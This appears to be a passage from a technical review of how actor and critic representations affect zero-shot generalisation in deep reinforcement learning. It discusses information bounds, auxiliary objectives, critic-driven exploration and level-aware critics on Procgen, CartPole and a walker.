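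Bertran and colleagues also derived a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the average return on the training levels, $J_{\text{train}}$, and on all possible levels, $J_{\text{all}}$. Garcin and colleagues state it in terms of the actor's representation $Z_A$:

$$J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{all}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and every expected return lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. A policy chosen without any information about the training levels would not be expected to do better on them than on others. Any systematic advantage on the training levels must therefore come from information about them, and a given amount of information can raise the average less when there are more levels. The limit is proportional to the square root of the information, so cutting the information by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%.

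*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) links policy to representation by arguing that a policy computed from a representation cannot contain more information about the levels than the representation does. *DRED* (2024) uses the same reasoning to justify training on an enlarged set of levels, so that individual levels are harder to recognise.

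However, the original theorem concerns how much the learned policy depends on which set of levels it trained on, whereas Garcin and colleagues measured how well the activations identify the current level within that set. Suppose an inspector has memorised the right answer for every training part and guesses on all others. It needs only the states "accept" and "reject", so its activations may contain no information about the level, yet it fails on new levels.

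The activations of a network with random weights may differ between levels because the backgrounds do, but the network plays no better on the training levels than on new ones. A low measured value of $I(Z_A;L)$ is encouraging but does not guarantee a small gap between performance on training levels and new ones.

### Adding other training objectives

If level information harms the actor, training objectives that increase it should lower returns. Garcin and colleagues tested four objectives with PPO, PPG and DCPG, a variant of PPG that trains its critic on delayed targets. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered images. Dynamics prediction trains it to predict how actions change the environment. Advantage prediction comes from DAAC, and MICo makes the distances between representations reflect differences in value. The table shows what percentage of the screens' level information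 the separate actor retained.

| Objective added to the actor | PPO | PPG | DCPG | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | – |
| Data augmentation | 54.3 | 74.9 | 76.7 | better in all three |
| Dynamics prediction | 61.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | tended to be better in PPG and DCPG |
| Advantage prediction | 53.2 | 63.3 | – | no noticeable change |
| MICo | 84.7 | 85.8 | 74.3 | generally worse |

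The results for MICo and dynamics prediction mostly fit the theory. MICo sharply increased level information in two algorithms and usually lowered returns. Dynamics prediction helped in the two algorithms where it reduced level information, but not in PPO, where level information increased. The results for the other two objectives do not fit. Data augmentation raised returns while barely changing level information, and advantage prediction removed much of the level information from PPG's actor without a noticeable benefit.

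Surprisingly, PPG improves on shared PPO even though it trains the actor's network to predict value. Garcin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing value information that holds in every level from value information specific to one level. For example, a goal close to the agent indicates that reward is near in any level, whereas a black background indicates this only in a level the agent has memorised.

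PPG learns to predict value from 32 rounds of experience at once, and training on such varied data favours patterns that hold across levels. When Garcin and colleagues varied the size of these batches, returns and value information rose only when the batches were large and diverse. They conclude that an actor benefits from information that holds across levels, and that what this information is about matters less.

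### How the critic affects exploration

The 37% rise in the actor's value information is surprising because PPO's separate actor never learns to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or whether the screens contained more of it. The actor retained 90% of the value information in the screens, compared with 89% for the shared network, so the screens it saw must have contained more.

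They conclude that the critic biases exploration. Its predictions determine the advantages, the advantages change the policy, and the policy determines which screens both networks learn from. Adding MICo to PPO's critic, without changing the actor's objective, made the screens more informative about value and lowered returns. Adding advantage prediction to the actor as well sharply improved returns, possibly because it cancelled the critic's influence.

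Another explanation is that a better policy leads to different screens, such as more of those close to a goal. Training one agent on another's experience would help separate the two explanations. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) did this with simulated robots in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, after shrinking the actors to as little as 1% of their normal size. Full-sized actors also performed worse when they learned from the small actors' experience, so the experience itself was poorer.

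The critics paired with small actors underestimated future reward. The standard method takes the lower of two critics' estimates, and using the average or the higher estimate instead often improved performance considerably. This supports the idea that critics affect exploration, but through a different mechanism. Mastikhina and colleagues used off-policy algorithms, which reuse experience from much older policies. Garcin and colleagues studied only on-policy algorithms, which update the policy using its own recent experience. It is not known whether their four measures would change in the same way in off-policy agents.

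### Giving the level's number to the critic alone

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the critic should know the level. They gave the critic the number of the current training environment and left the actor's inputs unchanged.

Their theory shows how a critic without this number can mislead the actor. Suppose an easy and a hard environment look identical and are equally common. The right action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the wrong action earns 0.9 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. Once the actor nearly always chooses correctly, a critic that cannot tell the environments apart predicts the average reward across both, about 0.6.

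| Environment and action | Reward | Advantage, critic without the number | Advantage, critic with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Easy, wrong | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard, right | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard, wrong | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

When the critic lacks the number, training encourages the wrong action in the easy environment and discourages the right one in the hard environment. These errors cancel on average, so in this simple model both critics eventually lead to the same policy. But an agent learns from individual samples, and the misleading ones can slow its learning or push it in the wrong direction.

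The effect also occurs with physical parameters. Liu and colleagues trained agents on two versions of CartPole, with gravities of 10 and 50. Agents earned more reward when their critic had a separate output for each version. This benefit disappeared when both versions had the same gravity or when the critic sent all its data through a single output.

On new terrains, a simulated two-legged walker achieved an average return of 90.7 with an ordinary critic and 190.4 with a critic that had one output per training terrain. On new levels of all 16 Procgen games, the same change to the critic raised the average normalised return by 40.8%. When Liu and colleagues also gave the terrain's number to the walker's actor, returns collapsed on both training and new terrains. Overfitting alone cannot explain the collapse on training terrains, where the actor had the correct number.

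Keshari found that a policy that presses buttons at random scores 3.15 and 1.17 on new levels of the Procgen games Heist and Miner, respectively. All the critics that Liu and colleagues compared led to lower scores, at most 0.28 in Heist and 0.80 in Miner. The two studies may have used different difficulty settings.

Another possible reason is the rule for choosing actions. Keshari's trained agents scored 5.93 in Miner when they sampled actions from their policy, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. Whatever the reason, Heist and Miner add little evidence about generalisation. Leaving them out would raise the average gain slightly, to about 44%.

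### Which context the actor still needs

These results are compatible with the theorem that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. The theorem concerns the network's inputs, and Garcin and colleagues measured what remained after most of the processing. On the assembly line, the specification is part of the context. The same triangular part may be good in one level and defective in another, so the actor must receive the specification, but it does not have to preserve that information all the way to the layer that chooses the action.

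A probe on that last layer could therefore miss the specification even if the actor had used it correctly. Probing earlier layers as well would help distinguish an actor that used a feature and then discarded it from one that never extracted it.

The actor also does not need the level's number if it has the features that change the best action. In Ninja, the best move is the same on both starting screens, so the actor does not need to distinguish the levels at that point. Under actuator inversion, by contrast, the actor must account for whether the controls are inverted.

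The actors that Garcin and colleagues studied have no memory and choose each action from the current screen. They are like an inspector who receives the specification with every part and so can discard it after each check. If the specification came only at the start, the inspector would have to remember it until the last part. Similarly, an agent that has to infer gravity from experience must keep its estimate in memory for as long as its later actions depend on it.
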